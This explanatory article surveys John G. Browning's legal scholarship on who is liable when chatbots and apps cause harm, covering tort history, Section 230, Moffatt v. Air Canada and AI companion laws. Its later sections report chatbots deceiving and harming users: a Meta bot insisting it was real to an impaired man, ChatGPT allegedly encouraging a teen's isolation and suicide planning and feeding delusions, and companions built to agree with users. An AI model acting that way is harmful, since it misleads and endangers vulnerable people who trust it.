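# John G. Browning on AI legal personhood and liability for harms caused by AI

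## Who is John G. Browning, and what legal rules does he work with?

John G. Browning is an American lawyer, law professor and retired appellate judge who writes about law and technology. Much of his recent work concerns liability, meaning who has to pay when software, particularly a chatbot, injures a person or ruins a reputation. Those who might be liable are the AI system itself, the business that offers it to customers (the deployer), the company that built it (the developer) and the person who typed the question. Browning looks for answers mostly in tort law, under which courts order compensation for civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

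### Career and writings

Browning earned his law degree at the University of Texas in 1989 and spent about three decades as a trial and appellate lawyer. His practice covered product liability, wrongful death, defamation and data privacy, among other fields, according to his Federalist Society profile, *John Browning*. In August 2020 Governor Greg Abbott appointed him to Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals, in Dallas, for a term ending that year (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Browning To Fifth Court of Appeals*, 2020). He served four months, from August 31 to December 31, according to Ballotpedia's *Judges appointed by Greg Abbott*.

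Browning joined the law faculty of Faulkner University in Montgomery, Alabama, in 2021. The university's page *John Browning* lists torts first among his courses. It also records his 2009 election to the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, summaries of American common law from which Browning takes many of his definitions. He was the first chair of the Texas state bar's task force on AI. His publications range from peanut allergies on aircraft to the posthumous admission of Black lawyers to the bar, and the biography printed with his talk *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law* credits him with five books and more than 75 law review articles.

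Four of those articles matter here. In *A Product by Any Other Name?* (Elon Law Review, 2024), Browning asks whether an app, or the algorithm inside it, can count as a product, which would make its maker liable for defects. In *Whose Bot Is It Anyway?* (Northern Illinois University Law Review, 2025), he asks who should be liable for content that a generative AI system produces. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Elon Law Review, 2026) is about whether defamation law, which presupposes a human speaker with a human state of mind, fits false and damaging statements composed by a chatbot. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (North Carolina Journal of Law and Technology, 2026) concerns AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Browning asks whether legislatures should restrict them, or whether courts can treat them as products with flawed designs or missing warnings.

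Two other 2026 articles are tangential to this subject. *The AI Advocate* is about AI in trial advocacy. *Staying Off the Android's Couch*, dated June 1, 2026 in the Georgia State University Law Review's *Hon. John G. Browning*, is about regulating chatbots in mental health care.

### Who can sue whom, and for what

An invented case can show how the rules differ. A hardware store's website has a chatbot licensed from a software company. A customer asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the chatbot recommends pouring in bleach followed by an acid cleaner. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the customer is hospitalized with damaged lungs.

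She can sue only a legal person, meaning anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, to sue and to be sued. Human beings and corporations qualify, so the store and the software company are possible defendants, but the chatbot is not. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, US law does not recognize AI systems as legal persons, and it remains unsettled whether an AI system is a product, a service, a platform or something else.

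The customer's most familiar claim would be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She would have to show that the store or the software company was careless and that this caused her injury. For example, the store may have put the chatbot online without testing it on any questions about chemicals. But if the store had tested it for months and the chatbot still gave this answer, her claim against the store could fail, even if she was badly hurt.

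If a human clerk had given her the same advice, it would be easier for her to recover money from the store. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong, so an employer is liable for harm caused by a careless employee even if the managers did nothing wrong. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot because it is not an employee and, since it is not a legal person, there is strictly speaking no wrongdoer whose fault could pass to the store. *Whose Bot Is It Anyway?* considers, among other questions, whether courts should still treat a chatbot like a human agent.

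Strict liability is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. It would help the customer a great deal, because she could focus on what was wrong with the chatbot rather than on how carefully it was made. Browning begins *A Product by Any Other Name?* with the history of how American courts came to apply strict liability to manufactured goods in the twentieth century.

### From a car wheel to a soda bottle

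During the Industrial Revolution, mass production broke up the old relationship between maker and buyer, and accidents multiplied. Injured people often faced an obstacle called privity of contract, the rule that a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to the party that had bought from it. In the invented case, that rule would defeat a negligence claim by the woman with the damaged lungs against the software company, because the store is the company's customer and she never dealt with the company.

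New York's highest court largely removed the obstacle in 1916. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and it collapsed under him when the spokes of one wheel, made of bad wood, crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had not inspected it, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) held the company liable to MacPherson. Under his rule, a maker must take care, whether or not it has a contract with the user, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Cardozo found it odd that the older rule protected the dealer, who was the one person almost sure not to use the car.

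Buick also could not avoid liability by pointing to the reputable firm that made the wheel, because Buick sold the finished product and had to put the parts through ordinary tests. Cardozo left open whether an injured user could also sue the maker of a part. Both points are relevant to chatbots, because the firm selling a finished service has often built it on another company's model.

Browning values the opinion for Cardozo's remark that precedents "from the days of travel by stage coach" do not fit the conditions of modern travel. One of the English decisions Cardozo had to deal with, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), did concern a mail coach that broke down. Browning quotes the line as an acknowledgment that courts must adapt their reasoning to new technology, and he wants readers to remember this when he turns to apps. Cardozo's own point was a little narrower. In the next sentence he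 explained that the principle about dangerous things stays the same, while the things it covers change with the needs of the time. Read that way, the remark supports applying old rules to new objects more than inventing new rules.

Browning wrongly introduces *MacPherson* as a strict liability case. He credits Cardozo with a test under which the plaintiff need only show that the defendant is in the business of selling such products and that the product reached the user without substantial change. That wording comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, which Browning cites in the same footnote. Cardozo wrote that the charge against Buick was "one, not of fraud, but of negligence". *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), an article on the decision, quotes a standard torts textbook as saying that *MacPherson* substantially abolished the privity rule for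 negligence cases. Under *MacPherson*, the woman in the example could sue the software company, but she would still have to prove that it had been careless.

The argument for dropping that requirement came in a 1944 California case about a waitress named Gladys Escola. She was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when the fourth one burst in her hand and cut through nerves, blood vessels and muscle. She could not identify anything specific the bottling company had done wrong. According to the case history *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, workers' compensation had paid her $42.60, and the jury awarded her $2,900.

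The state supreme court upheld the award under negligence law. Gibson (1944), writing for the majority in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". This doctrine lets a jury infer carelessness when the defendant had exclusive control of the object and the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen if people take care. The bottler controlled both the gas pressure and the inspection of the glass, and sound bottles do not usually explode when handled carefully.

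Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a different basis for it. In his concurring opinion, he argued that a manufacturer should incur "an absolute liability" when it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspection, and a defect injures someone. In a passage Browning quotes at length, Traynor reasoned that the manufacturer can foresee some hazards and guard against the return of others, while the public cannot. An injury may overwhelm the victim, but the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among everyone who buys the product. He also argued that placing the loss on the manufacturer discourages it from selling dangerous goods.

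Traynor also argued that an injured person, who does not know the manufacturing process, can hardly rebut a company's evidence that it took every precaution. Juries could often still infer negligence despite such evidence, so the negligence rule was already moving toward strict liability, and Traynor thought courts should impose that liability openly. He added that retailers already owed their customers a warranty of safety regardless of fault and could recover the loss from the manufacturer, but this required a second round of litigation. His point about proof applies fairly strongly to the drain cleaner example, since the customer cannot find out why the chatbot produced that answer.

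Traynor's concurrence in *Escola* was not binding, and the case did not change the rule. But Chamallas and Finley (2020), in *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno*, observe that lawyers often trace the birth of strict products liability to his opinion. California adopted his position in 1963, when he wrote for the court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, and section 402A followed two years later.

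### Three ways for a product to be defective

Browning takes the modern law from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which divides defects into three kinds. A design defect is a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided. The customer would argue that the software company could have added a filter to block recipes for toxic gas. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a flaw in the glass of one bottle in a batch. The nearest equivalent in the example would be a corrupted copy of the software that reached this one store without the filter the company had designed. Failure to warn means leaving out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable danger. In the example, the missing warning could be a notice telling customers not to rely on the chatbot for advice about mixing chemicals.

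Browning reports that plaintiffs suing apps and online platforms almost never claim manufacturing defects and instead rely on defects in design and warnings. This makes strict product liability less strict in these cases than its name suggests. A product can have a manufacturing defect even if the maker took all possible care, but the tests for design and warning defects depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so a court applying them asks something close to whether the maker was negligent.

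All of this applies only to products, which the same Restatement defines as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". A soda bottle plainly meets the definition. *A Product by Any Other Name?* centers on the dispute over whether software does.

### Section 230

An online business may also have a defense that does not depend on whether it took care or whether its product was defective. Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996, when only 7 percent of Americans had internet access. Browning explains that one aim was to override *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, in which a New York court held an internet service liable for a third party's libelous statements on its bulletin board. Section 230 of the Act protects both the users and the providers of an "interactive computer service", a term broad enough to include websites and apps. Courts may not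 treat either as the "publisher or speaker" of material that came from someone else, whom the statute calls an "information content provider".

Browning breaks the defense into three elements:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the unlawful content.
3. Another information content provider, and not the defendant, provided that content.

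The parties usually dispute the third. The statute defines a content provider broadly, as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helped create the harmful material cannot claim that it came only from someone else.

If the customer had found the bleach recipe in a review that another shopper posted on the store's website, Section 230 would very probably protect the store from a claim over publishing it. But in the invented case, the chatbot composed the recipe in reply to her question, so it is much harder to name another person who provided it. Browning builds on this difficulty in *Libel by Chatbot?*.

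Legal writers disagree about how much protection Section 230 gives in practice. Courts have generally read "publisher" and "speaker" broadly, in favor of immunity, and the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal writer Benjamin Wittes complain that judges have built platforms a "mighty fortress". Browning considers the record more mixed. He cites a review of court opinions from July 2015 to June 2016, in which judges declined to grant full immunity in about half the cases. He also credits the statute with making today's user-generated internet possible, because platforms that could be sued over any user's post would have had to censor heavily. Lawyers for injured users have tried to get around the statute by suing over an app's design instead of what someone posted on it. For that, they need a court to accept that the app is a product.

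## Can an AI system answer for its own acts, and if not, who does?

A company in trouble over its chatbot might try to blame the chatbot, as Air Canada seemed to do in a dispute over about $880. Browning uses the airline's defeat to introduce *Whose Bot Is It Anyway?*, his article on liability for AI-generated content.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to another page of the site, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip.

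Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly out and 845.38 to fly back. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, so Moffatt asked for the difference. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. On February 14, 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to refund the difference in fare, according to Skadden's *Recent Developments That Could Impact How Companies Offer AI-Based Customer Service Chatbots* (2024). The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers financial losses from reasonably relying on a careless false statement. According to the tribunal's reasons, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), Air Canada owed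 its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline objected that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, but it did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

The best-known passage deals with a different argument by Air Canada, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It answered that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

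Browning writes that Air Canada argued its chatbot should be responsible for its own actions. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* goes further and attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. But the phrase is the tribunal's interpretation of an argument about agents and employees, for which Air Canada gave no reasons. The argument was weak even without that interpretation. In a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a commentator named Higgins connects it with vicarious liability, but that doctrine would have made the airline liable. Nobody in the case developed a theory of AI personhood, and the tribunal dismissed the idea in a few sentences.

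The case may not have involved generative AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been choosing from answers people had written in advance. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

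The Moffatt decision also carries little formal weight. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicts that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court, and the law firm Jones Walker notes that the decision does not bind U.S. courts. Browning can use it as a vivid example, but an American plaintiff would need other authority.

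### Agent, product or user

In *Whose Bot Is It Anyway?*, Browning considers three ways to assign liability. A court could treat the chatbot as something like an agent, which would make the deployer vicariously liable. It could treat the chatbot as a product and hold the developers who trained and coded the model liable. Or it could place some of the responsibility on the user who entered the prompt.

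The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not quite follow any of these approaches. It found that the airline itself had been careless about the information on its website, without asking whether a chatbot's fault could pass to the airline or whether the chatbot was defective. This gives a victim a simple way to hold the deployer liable, but the victim must still prove carelessness, so the hardware store that had tested its chatbot for months might not be liable.

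Treating the chatbot as an agent would avoid that problem, but a chatbot lacks legal personhood. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) explains that a chatbot therefore cannot be an agent, although it can be an "instrumentality", a tool through which a business acts.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* offers one way to hold a business responsible for its chatbot, the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a business may be bound by what it led customers to believe its representative could do, whatever the representative's actual instructions were. Customers have little reason to check a chatbot's answers when it carries the company's branding and has an official customer-service role. The doctrine fits a promised discount better than a recipe for chlorine gas, because a customer injured by the gas is not asking the store to honor a promise.

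*AI Agents are not ready* objects more broadly that agency law assumes two parties, a principal who gives instructions and an agent who carries them out, while trainers, hosting companies, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The paper also argues that AI agents cannot fulfill an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. The first problem is probably more serious for a court that only wants to decide who compensates a victim, because if four companies have shaped the chatbot's behavior, it is not obvious which of them is the principal.

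Under the product approach, the developer would be responsible instead. In the drain cleaner example, the software company chose the training data and could have built in a filter, while the store may have had no access to either. This approach works only if a court accepts that software is a product.

The case for holding the user liable depends largely on what the user did. In *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning recounts that after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the company's owner, Elon Musk, said Grok had been "manipulated" and had been "too compliant to user prompts". Musk was putting some blame on users, but excessive compliance is also a fault in the system that xAI built. The company soon apologized and said it had reworked the system to prevent further abuse. Users have done nothing wrong when they ask an ordinary question of a chatbot like Tessa, which Browning also mentions.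 The National Eating Disorder Association offered Tessa to help prevent eating disorders and withdrew it after it gave people harmful advice.

Lawyers who file material a chatbot made up are in a different position. *Whodunit?* (Pearson, 2026) opens its critique of AI liability schemes with Steven Schwartz, who used ChatGPT for legal research soon after its release. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that did not exist. Browning titled a 2024 article on lawyers' use of generative AI *Robot Lawyers Don't Have Disciplinary Hearings – Real Lawyers Do*. The title fits a professional who had a duty to check the output and passed it on to a judge, but it would be a poor rule for the hardware store's customer, who was also the victim.

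### Browning on the people behind the chatbot

Browning does not appear to have published an argument for or against making AI systems legal persons, so readers have to infer his view from what he writes about the people who build them.

In *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning answers the objection that a chatbot cannot act intentionally because it does not understand its data. He argues that people curated the training data, set the parameters, wrote the algorithm and presumably built in safeguards that reflected the company's preferences. He compares this to a news organization hiring reporters and giving them workplace guidelines. He also writes that technical advances do not free a technology's creators from liability for its risks.

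If this is right, a court does not need to make the AI system a defendant, because it can always examine decisions that people made. But the argument does not settle which company should pay. Meta and Google, two of the companies Browning discusses, each developed and deployed their own chatbots. In the drain cleaner example, the software company that developed the chatbot chose its data and filters, and the store that deployed it decided to put it online without testing it on chemicals. Browning's reasoning would let a court examine both decisions.

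The comparison with a newspaper is of limited help because a newspaper is liable for a reporter's careless article even if its hiring and guidelines were sensible, whereas a chatbot has no fault of its own to pass on. Any fault must therefore lie in the company's own choices, but a company can choose data and safeguards carefully and still end up with a chatbot that gives dangerous answers. Browning concedes part of this when he writes that the lack of a human actor behind a defamatory statement "may force us to consider a different legal framework for assessing fault". But by the end of the article he wants courts to adapt the doctrines they already have, and he does not propose making the chatbot itself a defendant.

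### Utah, Colorado and Singapore

Legislatures can also decide who is responsible, and in *Whose Bot Is It Anyway?* Browning examines whether their rules could serve as models for tort law. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect on May 1, 2024, updated the state's consumer protection law to hold companies accountable for deceptive outputs of their generative AI. Browning describes Colorado's AI Act as a similar effort to protect consumers by holding AI developers and deployers accountable. He includes Singapore among the countries that have tried to create a framework for responsibility.

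Applying these rules in tort law would have uneven results. Utah's approach fits Moffatt's case well, because the chatbot misled a customer about a price and the company could not have blamed the software. It fits the drain cleaner case less well, because the advice was dangerous rather than deceptive in the usual commercial sense. Colorado's approach covers both the store and the software company, but a court would still have to divide the loss between them.

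According to Jones Walker, the private-law paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also leaves open how responsibility should be divided among developers, tool and platform providers, deployers, users and others when an autonomous agent causes harm.

Other American proposals would produce different outcomes for the same victim. MultiState reports that some states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others offer safe harbors to companies that follow risk management practices such as those published by NIST, the federal standards institute. Joint liability would typically let the customer collect her full damages from either company, and the two companies would then divide the cost between themselves. Under a safe harbor, she might get nothing from a company that had followed the recommended practices, even though its chatbot caused her hospitalization.

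Writing about defamation, Browning warns that without a federal law on harms from AI, victims will depend on state regulations and court rulings that may contradict one another.

### What a judgment against a chatbot would be worth

Corporations pose a problem for Browning's reasoning about human choices. As McDermott notes, they can act only through human agents, yet statutes let them own property and be sued in their own right. A chatbot's dependence on human choices is therefore not enough to show that it should not be a legal person.

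A stronger reason is that a corporation can pay. Suppose a jury awards the customer with the damaged lungs $300,000 against the hardware store's chatbot. The chatbot has no bank account, property or insurance, so she collects nothing. If her claim against the chatbot replaced her claims against the two companies, she would be worse off and the companies would escape liability. If she could still sue the companies, being able to sue the chatbot too would help her little.

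*Your Chatbot Will Soon Be Alive*, a commentary from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, makes much the same point by asking how much money an AI would have. It also asks whether negligence would be measured against a reasonably prudent person or a reasonably prudent bot, and whether suing one AI would make another behave any better. On the last question, *AI Agents are not ready* says that liability cannot deter AI agents.

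A legislature could try to solve the money problem by requiring every AI system to carry insurance or hold a reserve fund. The customer could then collect from it and might not need to find out which company was at fault. But the money would have to come from the store or the software company, and if it didn't cover her loss, she would bear the rest unless she could still sue them. Making the companies directly liable would achieve the same thing more simply. Traynor's argument that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among buyers depends on the defendant having customers and income.

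One version of AI personhood avoids this objection because it does not expect the AI to pay. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the legal scholar Michael Goodyear proposes treating an AI system as a fictitious legal person that commits the infringement, then using the rules of secondary liability to decide whether any human is liable too. Applied to tort law, this would supply the missing wrongdoer, whose fault could pass to an employer or deployer. However, Goodyear's proposal concerns copyright, and Browning does not make it. A court could also hold the deployer liable without the fiction, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case.

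### Could an AI system become a legal person?

Lawyers discussed the question long before chatbots were common. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum set out two thought experiments, which *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* revisits. In one, he considered what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee, managing property for someone else. In the other, he imagined an AI claiming rights under the US Constitution.

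Solum considered corporations as a possible precedent. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, he rejected the analogy because corporations still seemed to him to depend on the rights, privileges and property of human beings. Like Solum, Browning looks for the humans behind an artificial entity, but he asks who should compensate the people an AI harms, whereas Solum asked what could justify giving it rights.

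Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, takes a more open view in a 2024 essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum. She describes legal personhood as a "flexible and political concept" and says US law has never had a single definition of who or what counts as a person. Humans have justified their special status by citing their greater sentience, intelligence and capacity to learn, and in the past the law also made personhood depend on sex, race and national origin. This history shows that the law can change who or what counts as a person, but not that such a change would help someone injured by a chatbot.

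Others expect the boundary to move for social reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) thinks that current trends point toward some form of political recognition for AI systems, and he names corporate rights as one of two lines of legal authority advocates could use. In Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud*, Christopher Potts and colleagues suspect that society may sometimes want to hold adaptive agents themselves responsible, because nobody will be able to fully predict their behavior. Browning cites that piece in *Libel by Chatbot?* for two other points, that AI tools learn patterns from data and that AI platforms are responsible for how they combine words.

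Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces Idaho's 2022 law to a legislator who warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood for a similar list of things. North Dakota considered a ban that would have covered even corporations, but the legislature replaced it with a general definition of "person".

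Liebman objects that these bans do not fit the leading theories of personhood. On what he calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, which already includes corporations, ships and municipalities. Yet the sponsor of Utah's bill told a committee that the bill identified personhood as a human being, "and that's it". A rival theory treats personhood as a bundle of separate features, one of which is the ability to be held liable. On that view, a legislature could in principle let people sue an AI system without giving it the right to vote or own a house, though the victim would still need someone with money to pay the judgment.

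The bans on AI legal personhood change little for Browning's purposes, because they prevent suits against an AI system but still allow suits against its developer, deployer and user. Utah adopted its ban in the same year that its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act made companies answerable for their AI's deceptive outputs.

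## Does Browning think software and chatbots are products?

Browning generally does not think software and chatbots are products, although he accepts that some lawsuits over an app's design can succeed. In *A Product by Any Other Name?*, he identifies the obstacle as the Restatement's requirement that a product be tangible. He draws a comparison to the Netflix show *Is It Cake?*, whose contestants bake cakes that look like handbags and sewing machines. He writes that treating a technology platform as a tangible object seems about as sensible as cutting into a real designer handbag and expecting a treat.

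The joke leaves out part of the Restatement's rule, under which other items, such as electricity, are also products when people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. Browning mentions electricity only later, when he discusses a New Jersey case. He also reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suggested in 1991 that software might be a product, and that a federal court in Louisiana held in 2007 that it was. Other courts refused to apply strict product liability to video games and websites.

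### Why Rodgers and Herrick lost

Early plaintiffs faced two separate problems. A court might decide that the software was not a product, or it might apply Section 230, which protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content.

June Rodgers faced the first problem when she sued the foundation behind the algorithm that New Jersey courts used to estimate whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. In April 2017, a court had released Jules Black without bail the day after his arrest on a gun charge. According to the lawsuit, he murdered Rodgers's 26-year-old son Christian three days later. Rodgers alleged that the algorithm was defective because it ignored risk indicators such as possession of a firearm, and that Black had gone free because of his low score.

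The trial court ruled that the algorithm was neither tangible nor comparable to electricity, and that nobody distributed it commercially. It treated the algorithm's information and recommendations as speech. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed in 2020 that the algorithm was not a product. The trial court also found that the algorithm had not legally caused the death, because the judge was free to reject its recommendation. That reasoning would not help the maker of a chatbot that talks directly to the person it harms.

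Matthew Herrick lost his suit against the dating app Grindr because of Section 230. His former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of him on the app and sent men to his home and workplace for sex. One of Herrick's lawyers said more than 1,400 men came. Herrick complained to Grindr more than 100 times, but the company did nothing. He alleged that the app lacked available safeguards against impersonation and abusive users, and that Grindr had not warned him how people could misuse its location features.

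A federal court in New York dismissed his product claims in 2018, and the appeals court affirmed. The trial court reasoned that the harm came from profiles another user had written, and that the missing safeguards were ways of screening or removing those profiles, which is a publisher's work. It treated a required warning as another form of editing.

### How Lemmon v. Snap avoided Section 230

On May 28, 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at 113 miles per hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of the passengers opened Snapchat to record their speed with its Speed Filter, which could display the user's speed over a photo or video. Snapchat rewarded users with trophies and other recognition for what they shared, and many users believed it would reward a recording of 100 miles per hour or more.

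The parents of two of the men sued Snapchat's owner, Snap, for negligent design. They alleged that the filter and the reward system together encouraged dangerous driving, and they pointed to at least three other accidents linked to users trying to post high speeds. The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2021.

The appeals court considered the elements of the defense. Nobody disputed that Snap provided an interactive computer service. But the parents' claim rested on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, not on a publisher's duty to check, edit or remove material. Snap could have met the manufacturer's duty by removing the filter, without changing anything its users had posted.

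The claim also did not depend on content from someone else, since Snap had created both the filter and the rewards. The danger was the speeding, so the parents would have had the same claim even if the passenger had never sent the picture. Snap replied that the filter was a neutral tool and that the company was not responsible for what users made with it. The court answered that the parents were not complaining about anything users had made. If they had argued that other people's posts about speeding encouraged the men, they would have been treating Snap as a publisher, and Section 230 would have applied to that part of the case.

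The decision allowed the lawsuit to continue, but it did not establish that Snap was careless or that Snapchat is a product under strict liability law. Snap dropped the filter a month later, and Browning doubts that this was a coincidence. He observes that product suits can change a company's behavior through the threat of a trial and the forced disclosure of internal documents.

### Maynard and Omegle

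The Speed Filter was also at issue in *Maynard v. Snapchat*. In 2015 Christal McGee, aged 18, hit Wentworth Maynard's car in Georgia while driving at over 100 miles per hour, leaving him with a brain injury. She had allegedly told her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 to post it on Snapchat. The Maynards alleged that the filter's design encouraged speeding and that Snap's warnings against using it while driving were inadequate.

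The lower courts held that Snap had no duty to prevent McGee's dangerous driving. The Georgia Supreme Court disagreed in 2022, holding that Snap had to take reasonable care in designing the filter because it could reasonably foresee that the filter would lead to crashes. In 2023 the state's appeals court added that a jury could find the filter had helped cause the collision.

*Lemmon* and *Maynard* are Browning's best examples of courts treating an app as a product, but the plaintiffs in both sued for negligent design. They therefore had to show that Snap was careless, so neither decision does much to overcome the tangibility problem in a strict liability case.

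*A.M. v. Omegle.com* included a range of product liability claims. Omegle, a video chat site that paired strangers at random, matched an 11-year-old girl with a man who blackmailed her for three years into sending him obscene material. The girl's lawyers alleged that the design was defective because nothing stopped the site from pairing children with adults. A federal court in Oregon refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that she was suing over Omegle's design and not over anything another user had posted. The court added that Section 230 has an exception for certain claims about child sex trafficking, and that she had alleged enough for it to apply.

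This is hard to reconcile with *Doe v. Snap*, in which a Texas teenager alleged that Snapchat's disappearing messages and weak age checks had helped a teacher groom him. The court dismissed the claim because it depended on the messages the teacher sent. Browning notes that Omegle seemed to lack the safeguards found on mainstream platforms. A better distinction may be that Omegle itself matched the two people before either had sent anything.

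### Anderson and Browning's conclusion in 2024

In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 10-year-old girl died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people made themselves lose consciousness. TikTok's recommendation algorithm had shown her a video of it. Her mother alleged that the algorithm was defective because it recommended deadly videos, and that TikTok failed to warn of the danger. The trial court dismissed the suit in 2022 because it saw both claims as attempts to hold TikTok liable for publishing other people's videos.

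Browning offered this decision as useful guidance for judges, while noting that an appeal was pending. In August 2024 the Third Circuit revived the case, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else. The same court had refused in *Rodgers* to treat an algorithm as a product, partly out of concern for free speech. Treating software output as speech can therefore help a company defend against product liability claims while weakening its defense under Section 230.

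In 2024, Browning argued that Section 230 applies whenever a claim rests on failure to monitor or remove users' content, however lawyers label the claim. "It is that simple," he wrote. He accepted that suits like *Lemmon*, which isolate a harmful design feature, have a better chance. But he argued that a platform, unlike a manufacturer that knows the goods it sells, cannot be an expert on every subject its users might post about. He concluded that Section 230 and users' free speech rights bar the use of product liability suits to force platforms to redesign themselves.

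### The harms linked to AI companions

Two years later, in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, Browning discussed software that writes its own messages. He begins with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems after a stroke. In March 2025, Wongbandue left his home in New Jersey to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later.

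Several of the lawsuits concern suicides. Megan Garcia sued the AI companion company Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son to depend on it, discouraged him from talking to his mother and helped him plan his death. In another case, the heirs of Suzanne Adams allege that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself. By late January 2026, OpenAI faced 11 suits over mental health harms. None of the suits over AI companions had reached trial when Browning wrote.

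Browning traces much of the danger to the companies' business model. The companies want people to keep chatting because long conversations produce data for improving their models and can bring in money. Companions therefore send notifications, ask open-ended questions, remember personal details and display a "typing" bubble like a friend's. They also tend to agree with the user, which can reinforce a delusion. Browning also acknowledges benefits. In a study of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier, but could not establish whether chatting caused the loneliness or the reverse.

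The same design creates privacy risks. In October 2025 researchers reported that two companion apps had exposed more than 43 million messages from over 400,000 users on an unprotected server. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer five million euros, partly for processing personal data without a proper legal basis. Browning wants companies to explain in plain language what data they collect and to ask users to opt in.

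### New York, California and Congress

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, for penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

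California's law requires operators to take steps to stop a companion chatbot from producing content about suicide, and to publish their crisis protocols. The three-hour reminders are required only for users the operator knows are minors. Injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Browning reads the law as holding the business that offers the companion responsible even if another company built the underlying model. Both states' laws exclude chatbots used only for customer service, so neither would help the hardware store's customer.

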